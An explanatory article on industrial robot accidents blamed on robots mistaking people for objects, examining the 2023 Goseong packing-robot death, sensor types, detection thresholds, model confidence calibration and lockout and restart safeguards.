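# Robot injuries blamed on mistaking a person for an object

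## What it means for a robot to mistake a person for an object

Robots have killed and injured people in factories, homes and streets. Journalists often explain these incidents by saying the robot mistook the person for an object, as they did in 2023 after a vegetable-packing robot killed a man in Goseong, South Korea. In other cases, the object they named was a chess piece or a patch of dirt.

Saying that a robot "mistook" a person for an object implies that a sensor detected the person and that the software had separate categories for people and objects but chose the wrong one. Some robots do work this way, but many have no category for people, and some have no sensor pointed at the place where the person stood.

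### Task sensing and protective sensing

A robot's sensors can serve two purposes. Task sensing finds the workpiece, engineers' term for the thing a robot is there to grip, move, cut or clean up. Protective sensing serves only to stop or slow the robot when a person may be in danger. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, separates the two in its technical manual on industrial robots. It lists sensors that locate the arm and the objects around it as parts of the control system, and devices that detect an intruding worker as safeguards, along with fences.

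A robot can have excellent task sensing and no protective sensing, because improving one does not improve the other. Engineers develop task sensing with workpieces and judge it by how many the robot handles correctly, so the trials need not include a person. Many industrial arms have little sensing of any kind and replay positions that an engineer taught them.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that a team from the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka built to pick up electric-motor cores, insert three cables into each and solder them. To pick up a motor, the software compares the camera image with a reference picture of a single motor, finds the region that resembles it, and blacks out everything else. The program that steers the arm receives only this masked picture. It shifts the arm until the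 motor appears at the right angle, and then the arm descends to a fixed height and closes the gripper.

The masking makes the robot better at its job. With less than 20 minutes of training data per task, the robot completed 108 motors in a little over five hours on a live production line, and 322 of its 324 insert-and-solder operations succeeded. But the masking would also black out a worker's fingers if they lay beside the motor, along with the rest of the table, and nothing in the picture would keep the arm from coming down.

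A different system protects people. A LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with laser light, scans the cell from one corner, and software classifies whatever it finds as obstacle, robot or tool, with no class for a person. To train the system, the engineers used a simulated cell in which cuboids of random sizes moved at random as stand-ins for workers. These crude stand-ins are adequate because anything that comes close and is neither robot nor tool should slow or stop the arms. However, the software relies on rough boxes drawn around the robot's own parts, so a hand inside the box around the gripper would enter the next stage of processing labelled "tool". A neural network, or failing that the arm's built-in collision stop, would then have to catch the error. Kim and colleagues present the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

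After the factory run, a check for foreign objects was added to the motor-picking stage. It caught 98.3% of the test cases. That is a good rate for keeping stray screwdrivers out of the gripper, but if the check detected hands at the same rate, it would miss about one in sixty.

### What a sensor can report

The simplest sensor in these cases is the light beam. A lamp sends light to a receiver, and the device signals whether the light arrives. Engineers class it as a presence sensor, which detects only whether something is there. It has no categories for people or boxes, so it cannot confuse one with the other.

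A robot's response to a broken light beam depends on what the engineers connected the sensor to. Beside a conveyor, a broken beam may mean that a box has arrived and the arm should fetch it. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* describes a protective device that stops the machine when something interrupts its light field. A person who breaks the same kind of beam can therefore start one robot and stop another.

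A laser scanner sends out near-infrared light and uses the reflection to work out where an object is. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Safety of machinery* (2025) covers protective scanners that detect people or parts of people, but it leaves "complex classification or differentiation" of the detected object outside its scope. A scanner of this kind responds to anything large and reflective enough. The smallest object it must detect measures between 30 and 200 millimetres, depending on the model, so a scanner with a 200-millimetre limit is not guaranteed to detect an outstretched hand.

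Cameras can also detect an object without identifying it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022) sets requirements for a camera that views a fixed pattern, such as a black-and-white checkerboard, and triggers when something blocks part of the view. The method needs no information about the object's shape, thickness, surface or location. Engineers determine what such a camera can detect by placing standard test pieces in front of it. IEC's working group still recommended independent expert review and considered these devices unsuitable for safety uses where a high level of confidence could not be achieved.

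A classifier is software, now usually a neural network, that assigns a camera image, or a region of one, to a category from a list. A machine with a classifier can literally mistake a person for a box, provided the list contains both. If the list has no category for people, the classifier must label a person as something else or as background. Classifiers provide the richest information of all these devices, but they can also fail in the most ways. An odd posture, unusual clothing, poor light or a half-hidden body can change the category, whereas a person interrupts a beam regardless of what they are wearing.

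### Missed detections and false alarms

Any detector can fail in two ways. In a missed detection, a person is present but the system does not register a person or, if it has no category for people, does not register anything. In a false alarm, the system reacts to a person or hazard that is not there. If the detector produces a score, someone has to choose the score at which the machine reacts, and a choice that makes one failure less common makes the other more common.

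As an invented example, suppose a camera above a robot scores everything that passes from 0 to 100 by how much it looks like a person. In one week, people enter the area 100 times, and cartons, swinging cables and puffs of steam cross its view 1,000 times.

| Robot stops at a score of | People missed, out of 100 | Needless stops, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 220 |

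Moving the threshold from 80 to 20 avoids 11 missed detections a week but causes 215 extra stops. The camera is no better, and every carton and worker gets the same score as before. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the engineers need a detector whose scores for people and cartons overlap less.

The Neuromeka monitor has two such thresholds. It divides the space around the robot into cubes five centimetres across, and a neural network computes the probability that an outside object occupies each cube. A cube counts as occupied if that probability is above 0.5. The robot stops when more than 0.1% of its working zone is occupied, and slows to 70% of normal speed when only the surrounding strip exceeds that threshold.

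Early on, a network the engineers had trained only in simulation tended to report obstacles in empty space, partly because the simulation lacked the real cell's cables and tubing. They corrected these false alarms by adding just under eight minutes of recordings of the real cell with nobody in it to the training data. Such a correction makes a network more likely to report empty space, so missed detections need to be counted again too.

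Needless stops cost money, so there is pressure to set thresholds that stop the robot less often. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of ten motors being made with workers nearby and calculated how much time would be lost under different rules. Their monitor added 9% to production time, while a simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever the laser detected anything within 20 centimetres of the table added 23%. They did not compare how many people each rule would miss.

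### What "confident" can mean

Reports of robot accidents sometimes describe a machine as confident or certain. For software that computes probabilities, these words can have a definite meaning, though often a narrower one than readers would suppose. Many classifiers divide a total of 100% among the categories on their list, so a score of 99% for "box" means that "box" fits far better than the other categories. Readers can take it to mean that no person is there in 99 out of 100 such cases only if someone has checked that the scores match outcomes. Statisticians call scores that pass this check calibrated.

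The gap is wider still for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) was the first study of whether these models' confidence matches their success rate, and it found that the two did not match well.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) examines one of them, OpenVLA, in detail. At each step OpenVLA makes seven choices, one for each dimension of the robot's movement, and assigns a probability to each option. High confidence means that most of the probability is on one option. It doesn't measure whether the movement will accomplish anything, and a robot can keep producing high-confidence actions after its gripper has closed on air.

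Godwin tested whether low confidence predicted failure, using 100 simulated set-ups, of which the unmodified model, OpenVLA, completed 58. The score was the chance that a randomly picked failure looked riskier than a randomly picked success, so guessing would score 0.5. OpenVLA's own confidence scored 0.4485. Further training on successful and failed attempts raised this to 0.7327, while the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. The tests covered only one model on simulated household-style tasks, so the exact figures will not carry over to other robots, but they are a good reason not to assume that a robot's confidence is well founded.

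Neither a light beam nor an arm replaying a taught path computes a probability, so calling either one confident describes nothing inside the machine. Engineers can, however, measure how reliable such equipment is. *Safety of machinery* sets a minimum probability of detection for laser scanners, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the figures that machine builders use for safety circuits, including the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. These numbers describe how a type of device performs over many trials or hours, and the device does not calculate them when a worker steps in front of it.

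### What the machine treated the person as

Many of these machines have no category for people, so it is more useful to ask what the machine treated the person as. The question has four main answers.

The robot may have treated the person as a workpiece and gripped, pressed, cut or swept them accordingly. This comes closest to the popular idea of a mix-up, but it can happen even if the robot has no system for classifying objects. An arm that closes on whatever occupies a certain spot will close on a hand there too.

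A robot said to have mistaken a person for an object may not have detected the person at all. In one accident in OSHA's manual, a worker entered a robot's space while it was running automatically, and the rear of the arm pinned the worker against a post. OSHA lists perimeter guarding that let a person in without stopping the machine as a possible cause. The rear of an arm doesn't handle workpieces, so the robot could not have mistaken the worker for one.

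The robot may have detected an object but wrongly predicted its motion. This matters most for vehicles, whose software has to estimate where everything nearby will be a few seconds later. Mislabeling an object can cause a wrong prediction, but the software can also mispredict the motion of something it labeled correctly.

Or the robot may have treated the person's action as the wrong kind of event. In another accident from the manual, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor sent the signal for the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. The sensor worked, but the robot's control logic treated a restored beam as a reason to resume and had no signal for someone cleaning the reflector.

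Mistaking a person for an object and not registering the person at all can look the same from outside. If a robot crushes a hand resting on a motor, the software might have classified the hand as a motor, or it might have masked out the hand and closed the gripper on the motor underneath. Telling the two apart requires sensor records or a description of the control program. The remedies also differ, since a better classifier would not have helped the worker pinned against the post.

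A robot may also treat a person as an obstacle, as the Neuromeka monitor does with everyone who comes near. This is usually harmless, because the danger depends on what the robot does next. Robots stop for obstacles, slow down or steer around them, whereas they approach workpieces and apply force to them. Treating a person as an obstacle is dangerous when the response itself can cause harm, for example if an arm freezes with someone already trapped under it, or if a vehicle plans its route around a pedestrian as though the pedestrian were a post.

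### The usual safeguards

Five safeguards recur in accounts of robot accidents. An interlocked guard is a fence or gate wired so that opening it stops the machine. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening that stops the machine when anything breaks a beam. It protects a person only if the machine can stop before they reach the danger. An emergency stop is a button or cord for stopping the machine by hand. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and locking it off so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside. Force limiting means designing a robot so that its contact with a body stays below set force and pressure limits.

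The emergency stop is the weakest of these as a first defence, because someone has to see the danger and reach the button in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* notes that the European and international standard for emergency stops treats them as complementary to other protection. Studies in Sweden and Japan, which OSHA cites, found that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing and repair rather than normal running. Lockout is important because people have a reason to be inside the fence at those times.

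All five come from industrial practice, and the rules behind them do not cover every robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots, does not apply to household products or to service robots in places open to the public.

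## The vegetable-packing robot in Goseong, South Korea, 2023

Goseong is a rural county on South Korea's southern coast. In 2023, a plant there packed bell peppers and other vegetables for export, and two pick-and-place robots moved the full boxes from a conveyor belt onto pallets. Such robots are common in South Korean farming areas, where the workforce is shrinking and ageing, according to *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press (AP) report in the Daily Herald.

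The man who died was in his forties and worked for a company that installs industrial robots. The company had sent him to find out whether the machine was working properly. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, citing Goseong police, says the accident happened at about 7:45 p.m. on Tuesday 7 November, while he was checking the robot's sensor. *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story in The Korea Times, says the arm pushed his upper body down against the conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. He died in hospital. Police did not release his name.

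The man had planned to test the robot on 6 November, but problems with its sensor delayed the test by two days, according to *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023). He died on the evening of Tuesday, 7 November, the day before the rescheduled test, apparently while getting the machine ready. Sarkar and LBC's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023) both date the accident to Wednesday, 8 November. This must be a mistake, because police were already describing the accident to Korean reporters that day, and AP also dates it to Tuesday evening.

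The robot may not yet have been in normal use, since its test had been postponed. AFP reported that it was lifting boxes of peppers at the time, which would mean it was at work, but Asia Business Daily said only that lifting boxes was the robot's job. If engineers were still setting the robot up, its guards and program may also have been unfinished.

Reporters also disagreed about the arm's movements. Asia Business Daily printed a police account in which the gripper lifted the man. AP reported that the arms snatched him and pressed him against the belt, and AFP mentioned only the push. A robot that picks up boxes usually lowers its arm, closes its gripper and then lifts, so a push onto the belt would come before any lifting and could have caused the injuries by itself. Nobody has published medical findings on how much of the harm came from the gripper closing and how much from the arm descending.

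### How the story formed

On Wednesday 8 November, the South Korean news agency Yonhap, citing police, reported that the robot appeared to have identified the man as a box. The same day, Asia Business Daily reported that police believed the sensor had recognised him as a box, though its headline stated as fact that the robot mistook a person for a box. AFP passed Yonhap's version on to newspapers abroad and kept the uncertainty, reporting that the machine had "apparently" failed to tell him from the boxes and "appears to have malfunctioned".

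Later accounts dropped the doubts about the mistake. The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023) stated it as fact in the first sentence and cited Yonhap only for the report that the robot had grabbed the man. LBC mentioned neither Yonhap nor the police. Sarkar kept "allegedly" for the malfunction but not for the mistake.

AP published its own interviews with Goseong police on Thursday 9 November. Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the police station, said the robot "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets" and was not an advanced machine running on artificial intelligence. A second official, who withheld his name because he did not have permission to talk to reporters, also said the robot was not very sophisticated. He said this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The robot's sensors were there to identify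 boxes, he said, and security video indicated that the man had moved near it with a box in his hands, which had probably set it off.

The denial was easy to find. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried it in a shorter version of AP's report, which said police were looking into possible human error. In the longer version, which The Star in Malaysia also ran as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to problems with the machine.

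Even so, the box story continued to appear, sometimes in articles that drew on AP's report. Small (2023), in *Worker Is Crushed by a Robot That Mistook Him for a Box*, repeated it the day after AP published the denial. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) combined the two accounts and used the official's remark about an unsophisticated machine to explain why the robot could not tell the employee from the box. The robot probably could not tell them apart, but the same is true of any machine that does not identify objects, and the explanation leaves out that the official was denying a mix-up.

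VOA Learning English's *Industrial Robot Crushes Worker in South Korea* (2023), a simplified retelling for English learners, reversed the official's denial. It said the official told AP that investigators were considering whether the robot had mistaken the worker for a box. It then immediately mentioned that the worker was holding a box, which made this evidence against the mix-up seem to support it.

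The Goseong police gave both accounts, about a day apart, and released no document with either. The first was an early belief, and none of the reports explains its basis. The second deserves more weight because the official who gave it, though anonymous, cited video, and it fits what Kang said under his own name. But it doesn't settle the cause, because a video can show where the man, the box and the arm were but not what signal the sensor sent. The official said only that the box had "likely" triggered the robot.

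### How a box sensor could cause the injury

None of the reports identifies the robot's maker, the type of sensor or the program that moved the arm. The following sequence is therefore an inference from Kang's description and from how simple palletising robots, which stack goods on pallets, generally work.

1. Boxes travel along the conveyor and halt one at a time against a stop, where a light beam crosses the belt.
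2. A box blocks the beam. The sensor sends a signal, which the robot's controller treats as meaning that a box is ready.
3. The controller checks that the arm is free and the gripper open, and starts the picking program.
4. The arm swings over the stop, comes down to a height that an engineer has taught it, closes its gripper, lifts, and carries the load to the pallet.

Suppose the man was leaning over the belt to look at the sensor, holding a box, and the box or his sleeve blocked the beam. The controller would receive the same signal as from a box on the belt and start the same program, which doesn't require identifying what is under the arm. His head and chest would be in the arm's downward path, and because the taught height is lower than his back, the arm would press him onto the belt. If something resists, the controller of such an arm usually increases the motors' force to bring the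 arm back to its programmed position, until the arm gets there or reaches some limit.

Testing the sensor may itself have started the arm. The obvious way to check a box sensor is to put a box in front of it, which would explain why the man was holding one, although the police did not give a reason. If the arm was powered and in automatic mode, a working sensor would have detected the box and brought the arm down on him. The accident would then resemble one in OSHA's manual, in which a service worker wiped a reflector, which restored the beam and restarted the robot.

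The earlier trouble with the sensor suggests two more possibilities. The sensor may have been failing to detect boxes, in which case the robot would have stood still and looked switched off while it waited for a signal. If the man then got the sensor working while he was within reach, the arm would have moved at once. Or the sensor may have been signalling boxes when there were none, in which case the arm could have come down with nothing in the beam. Sarkar mentions problems with the sensor but doesn't say what they were.

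Someone else could also have started the robot. Asia Business Daily noted in the same article that a few months earlier, in June 2023, a woman died in Jangseong, in the south-west of the country, when a colleague accidentally operated a factory robot she was cleaning. None of the reports from Goseong mentions a second person at the controls, but Asia Business Daily reported that police planned to question the site's safety managers, so other people may have been at the plant that evening.

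Asia Business Daily cites official figures showing that industrial robots killed or injured 355 people in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, 29 of whom died. The robot caught or pinched the person in 187 cases (53%) and collided with them in 121. Sarkar reports that a study counted 41 deaths from industrial robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and that many of those in which a robot struck someone happened during maintenance. These figures don't establish what happened in Goseong, but they show that robots crushing the people servicing them is a familiar kind of accident, which can be explained without supposing that the robot mistook a person for a box.

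If the sequence above is right, "malfunction" is the wrong word, because the sensor detected a blocked beam and the arm ran its program. "Human error" is not much better if readers take it to mean the dead man's error. Someone checking a box sensor has to get close to it and set it off. If the arm was live while the man did this, part of the error lay with whoever arranged the check that way, or with a design that made a safer check impractical.

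### What would have to be true for the robot to have taken him for a box

The robot could have literally mistaken the man for a box only if it had more equipment than the police described. A camera or three-dimensional scanner would have had to cover the place where he stood, and software would have had to search the images for boxes and identify part of his body as one. The arm would then have had to move to that spot because of this identification, rather than because an engineer had programmed it to go there every time.

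Kang's description makes such a system unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Engineers used cameras to find boxes by their edges long before modern neural networks, and a police officer could fairly say that a robot with one of these older systems doesn't run on artificial intelligence. The unnamed official's statement that the sensors were designed to identify boxes doesn't settle the question either, because it could refer to a camera or, loosely, to a light beam.

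Even if the robot used a camera, it might not have mistaken the man for a box. According to the official, he was holding one. The software could have classified that box correctly and sent the gripper to fetch it without detecting the man, and the arm would still have crushed him.

The table lists five ways the arm could have started, all compatible with the reported injuries. The unnamed official's account supports the first.

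| What started the arm | Did the robot take the man for a box? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The box in his hands blocked the sensor | No. It responded to a real box | Video matched with the times in the controller's log |
| His hand or body blocked the sensor | Only loosely. It responded as it would to a box | The same |
| A faulty sensor reported a box when nothing was there | No | A test of the sensor, or a log of signals while the view was clear |
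| Another person started the robot | No | A log from the control panel, or a witness |
| Camera software marked his body as a box | Yes | The saved picture and what the software marked in it |

Police may have meant the second of these when they told Korean reporters that the sensor had recognised him as a box. If so, they were loosely saying that he had set off a sensor meant for boxes, and the official who spoke to AP was rejecting the literal version, which had by then been reported around the world. The two police accounts would then be closer than they look, though they would still differ on whether his body or the box in his hands had set off the sensor.

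Investigators could probably have settled much of this in an afternoon by identifying the sensor, reading the program, and testing the robot with a box and then a dummy. If they did this, they have not published the results.

### Which safeguards were in place

The news reports contain almost nothing about the robot's safeguards, and no information on the state of any interlocked guard, lockout, reduced-speed test mode or force detection. The accident still allows some inferences about them.

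An interlocked guard should stop a robot when someone opens the gate to approach it. The man was within reach of a moving arm, so either there was no such guard, it failed, someone had bypassed it, or he entered by a route it did not cover. One possible route is the opening for the boxes, where muting (automatically suspending a protective sensor to let goods through) can leave a gap. He may also have been inside the fence with the gate closed behind him, since an interlock that monitors only the gate cannot detect anyone inside.

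A British death that began similarly shows how much an investigation can add. In April 2017, a robotic packing arm crushed Andrew Tibbott, 48, when he tried to clean a sensor on a bagging line in West Yorkshire. The Crown Prosecution Service notice *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* explains why he could get so close. The line had a safety fence and a system to cut the power when anyone stepped inside, but somebody had deliberately disabled or bypassed them within weeks of the line's installation in 2015. Without that finding, his death could also have been blamed on a robot's mistake. Nobody has said publicly whether the Goseong robot had a safety fence.

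Lockout is the one safeguard that was almost certainly missing, because an arm with its power locked off can't carry out a pick, and this one moved. There may have been a practical reason, since a technician can't test a sensor without power. But many robots have separate supplies for the motors and the controls, so a technician can lock off the motors and still watch the sensor's indicator lamp while holding a box in front of it. It is unreported whether the Goseong robot allowed this.

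Long before the Goseong accident, the Korean accident analysis *재해사례연구 기계분야* ("Accident case studies, machinery") described the same danger in a death in the same province in April 2002. A robot that moved parts between two presses had stopped, and a worker went in between them to check whether a proximity sensor was working. The robot suddenly moved and struck his head, which then hit the press. The analysis listed among the causes the failure to cut the main power and the use of an unskilled person to inspect a robot. It recommended lockout, a fence, an interlocked entrance and skilled inspectors. The man in Goseong worked for a robot company, so a lack of skill is a less likely explanation there, but the other three remedies would still apply.

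Technicians who need to work near a moving robot arm can use a reduced-speed test mode. In this mode, the arm usually moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while someone holds down an enabling switch, so a signal from a box sensor would not be enough to start it. The Goseong robot was therefore probably in automatic mode, unless another person was holding the switch. The man himself is unlikely to have been holding it if, as the official said, he had a box in his hands. Reduced speed might also have given him time to get clear, since the arm would have taken at least two seconds to move half a metre.

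Small wrote that the plant used "cobots", collaborative robots built to work alongside people, which normally limit the force of contact. If so, the main question would be why the limit did not protect him. But nothing the police told AP supports this, and Kang described a plain machine for stacking boxes. Many ordinary industrial arms have collision detection, which stops the arm when the motors have to push harder than expected. Engineers often set it to protect the gripper and the gears, and if the Goseong robot had it, it did not keep the force low enough to save him.

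Sarkar quotes Christopher Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who told MailOnline at the time that robots can sense only a little of their surroundings and so have only "limited awareness" of them. This explanation is general enough to fit the case whichever sensor the robot had. But a fence or a locked switch would have protected the man even if the robot could not sense him.

### What became of the case

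In their first statements, Goseong police said they would question the safety managers and look for negligence. Kang told AP that the police were also looking into possible defects with other agencies. The plant's owner, which English-language reports call either the Dongseong or the Donggoseong Export Agricultural Complex, called for a "precise and safe" system.

Searches in Korean found no referral to prosecutors, no finding by the labour ministry and no court ruling. They covered little of the Korean press from 2023, so there may well have been an outcome that was not reported abroad. Official findings can come quickly. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes the death of another man, killed by a palletising robot in the same county in September 2026. Only days later, *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026) reported the ministry's finding that nobody had carried out lockout.

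The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from artificial intelligence, also lists the case, as *Incident 599*. The entry is based on two newspaper articles, from the Guardian and The Telegraph, which both report that the robot mistook the man for a box. It does not include AP's report, so it omits the denial and the detail that the man was holding a box. The editors' summary is somewhat cautious, stating that the robot "is reported to have" killed a man when it failed to tell him from the boxes.

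The rest of the entry is less careful. It gives the date as 8 November, which is one day too late. It lists an unknown developer of "an AI system", although Kang told AP that the machine was not one. It also calls the victim an employee of the distribution centre, although the Guardian's article on the same page opens by calling him a robotics company worker.

Software then classified the incident under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's scheme of AI risks. It labeled AI as the main cause, the risk as "lack of capability or robustness" and the timing as after deployment, even though the man was preparing the robot for a test run. Anyone who uses these labels to count AI failures will include Goseong, and may conclude that the robot needed better recognition. If the official AP cited was right, the robot instead needed to be switched off while the man held a box in front of its sensor.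 The Japanese version of the entry, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599*, is based on the same two articles.

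## Factory robots that had no means of detecting a person

Robert Williams, 25, was the first person killed by a robot in the United States. He died at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. The plant kept parts on tall racks, and one-ton transfer vehicles fetched them with mechanical arms. According to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026), the automated inventory system had a fault that day, so Williams had to collect parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a rack, where the arm of a vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind.

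The robot then kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne is a researcher at NIOSH, the US government's workplace-safety research institute. The robot apparently had no way to detect that anything had happened. A machine with a sensor for people, or even for obstructions, would probably have stopped or signalled a fault.

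Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to repair a robot. The robot stood behind an interlocked fence that cut the power when unhooked. Posch writes that Urada climbed over the fence instead, so the power stayed on, and that he accidentally set the robot moving and its arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know the controls or realise that opening the fence would stop the machine. Posch relies on news reports, which do not explain why Urada climbed over.

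In July 1984, a 34-year-old die-cast operator died after the back end of a hydraulic robot pinned him against a "safety pole". He had 15 years' experience, and many at the company considered him one of the best at working with its two robots. According to Posch, he had crossed the safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, which bypassed the interlocked entrance. Layne adds that he had not shut off the power or locked it off. This is probably the accident in OSHA's manual in which the rear of an arm pinned a worker against a post. Early records are patchy, and Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, called this the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier.

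None of these accounts mentions any protective sensing beyond the interlocks. Robots without such sensing remained normal for decades. In 2016, *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, by Murashov, Hearl and Howard, still described most industrial robots as "unaware of their surroundings". When a robot is said to have mistaken someone for an object, a simpler possible explanation is that it had no means of detecting a person.

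### The noodle plant in Goseong, 2026

At 11:59 a.m. on 21 September 2026, a palletising robot crushed the upper body of a contractor's employee, a man in his forties, at a noodle plant in Goseong, the county where the vegetable-packing robot killed a man in 2023. The plant belongs to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the South Korean food company Ottogi. Ottogi described the accident a week later in a stock-exchange disclosure, which NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) summarised.

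According to the disclosure, two workers went into the robot's working area to look into a fault. When they had finished, one came out and, believing the other had too, pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and trapped the other man, who was still inside, between its arm and a pallet. Surgeons operated on a burst fracture in his lower back, but he developed sepsis and acute kidney failure and died on the evening of 25 September.

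According to 설, the plant was testing how the robot loaded export goods onto pallets when the problem arose. Staff stopped the robot, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave. He was still tidying products on the pallet when the robot restarted, which might be why he had stayed behind.

Other reports differ on what he was doing. *'오뚜기SF 공장' 40대 작업자 압착 사고로 숨져* (최, 2026) cited police as saying that he was loading noodles at about 11:45 a.m. when a sorting machine caught him. Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026) reported that he had gone under the robot to inspect it and that the arm pressed him against the floor. In every version, the machine ran while he was within its reach.

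The worker's colleague, not the robot, was mistaken about whether a person was there. The robot received a reset signal and, as far as the reports show, had no information about whether anyone was inside. None of the reports mentions a fence, an interlocked gate or a presence sensor. Even with an interlocked gate, the robot could have restarted in the same way if the colleague had closed the gate with the worker still inside.

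최 wrote in a follow-up report on 30 September that the labour ministry had found that nobody carried out the lockout required for robot repairs and inspections. The dead man normally drove a forklift. Police and the ministry were investigating how he came to be inspecting a robot and whether supervisors were in place. The case falls under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which can make managers criminally liable for deaths caused by safety failures.

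The ministry ordered work at the site to stop on 25 September, the day the man died. Ottogi said the robot would stay out of use until the authorities had finished investigating and confirmed that it was safe.

The evidence for this accident is much better than for the 2023 death because it includes a description of how the robot restarted and an official finding about the missing safeguard. But the description comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. The company attributes the accident to what one worker believed, and does not explain why pressing a button once could start the arm while another man was inside.

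### How lockout works

Lockout means nobody has to rely on a belief about who is inside the robot's working area. Details vary between countries and machines, but when two people enter, the usual procedure is roughly as follows.

1. They tell the people nearby that they are going to shut the robot down, and stop it with its normal controls.
2. They switch off the main power isolator and close the valve that supplies compressed air.
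3. Each of them fastens a personal padlock to the isolator and keeps the only key. A metal clasp with several holes lets any number of people add a lock. A tag on each lock gives its owner's name.
4. They release or block any energy left in the machine. An arm can sag under its own weight when its motors lose power, and a gripper can still close on air left in the hoses.
5. They press the start button to confirm that nothing moves, then set the controls back to off.
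6. When the work is done, they clear away their tools and check that everyone is out. Each person removes only their own lock, and the power can come back on only when the last lock is off.

At Ottogi SF, the second man's padlock would still have been on the isolator when his colleague came out. Even if the colleague had made the same mistake about where the second man was and pressed the reset button, the arm would have had no power.

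The personal lock distinguishes lockout from switching the machine off. Anyone can turn a switch back on or release an emergency stop that someone else has pressed. A tag without a lock is only a request to leave the machine off. A single lock for the whole group is also weaker than personal locks, because whoever has the key still has to work out whether everyone has left.

### What should happen at a restart

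People skip lockout, and some jobs cannot be done with the power off, so engineers also try to make an accidental restart difficult. This matters most after a protective stop, for example when someone has opened an interlocked gate. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because the person who closed it, or a colleague, may still be inside.

The robot should instead wait for a manual reset. Safety standards for machine controls generally require that the reset only makes the machine ready for a separate start command. The reset button should be outside the danger area, out of reach of anyone inside, and where the person pressing it can see the whole area. In a palletising cell, a head-high stack of goods can block that view.

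Engineers have several ways to cover places that the person pressing the reset button cannot see. One is a second reset button deep inside the cell. Before every restart, someone has to walk in and press it, then leave, close the gate and press the outer button within a set time. Another is a trapped-key lock, in which the robot cannot run without the key that opens the gate, and the person going in keeps that key with them. A laser scanner inside the cell can also block a restart for as long as it detects anything. It does not have to distinguish a person from a pallet, but it needs a clear view and a setting fine enough to detect someone crouching.

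A horn that sounds for a few seconds before the robot moves is the weakest of these, because it helps only people who hear it, understand it and can get out in time.

Lockout and these restart measures protect against different mistakes. Locking off the power supply protects a person anywhere in the cell, including in any blind spots the scanner has, but only if someone does it. A scanner works even when everyone has forgotten about it.

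On 8 January 2025, a robotic arm at Multisteps, a packaging manufacturer in Queensland, Australia, restarted, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. According to a 2026 summary by OWHSP, the state's work-safety prosecutor, the plant had no procedure for isolating the machine and no safeguard to ensure the arm was in a safe state before workers approached it. The company pleaded guilty to failing in its safety duty. On 29 July 2026, a magistrate fined it A$125,000, out of a possible A$1.5 million, without recording a conviction.

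OWHSP's summary doesn't identify what restarted the arm or what the worker was doing there. The offence was exposing workers to a risk of death or serious injury, and the missing procedure and safeguard were enough to establish it without a finding about what the robot sensed.

### Why people are inside when a robot starts

Most industrial robots don't need anyone near them during normal operation. People go in when something has gone wrong, such as a jam, a dropped part or a sensor that doesn't respond. The robot has often stopped by then, but if it is only waiting for a signal, fixing the problem may send that signal and start the robot again.

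That may be what happened in the South Korean press accident of April 2002, in which a robot struck a worker who was checking a proximity sensor on a press at a plant making LCD monitor frames. *재해사례연구 기계분야* doesn't explain why the robot moved, but if it was waiting for a signal from this sensor, a successful test would have started it. Besides the live power and the missing fence, the analysis criticised the lack of a helmet, which might have softened the blow but would not have stopped the robot.

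The same thing can happen with a machine that has protective sensing. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes the death of a 45-year-old warehouse worker in Washington State in 2015. A driverless forklift at a water-bottling company had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected something in its path. Investigators believe it was a piece of plastic caught on the raised forks, and that the man bent or knelt under them to pull it away. The forklift was designed to continue automatically once its path was clear. When he removed the plastic, the sensors no longer detected an obstruction, and the forks came down on him.

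The forklift had sensors for people and objects in its path, but the man was probably outside their view. Its control system restarted it automatically once the path was clear, whether the obstruction had fallen off or a man had just removed it from underneath. The manufacturer instructed users to press the emergency stop before clearing anything, which would have prevented the restart. But the design made his safety depend on remembering a step that made no visible difference, because the forklift was already still.

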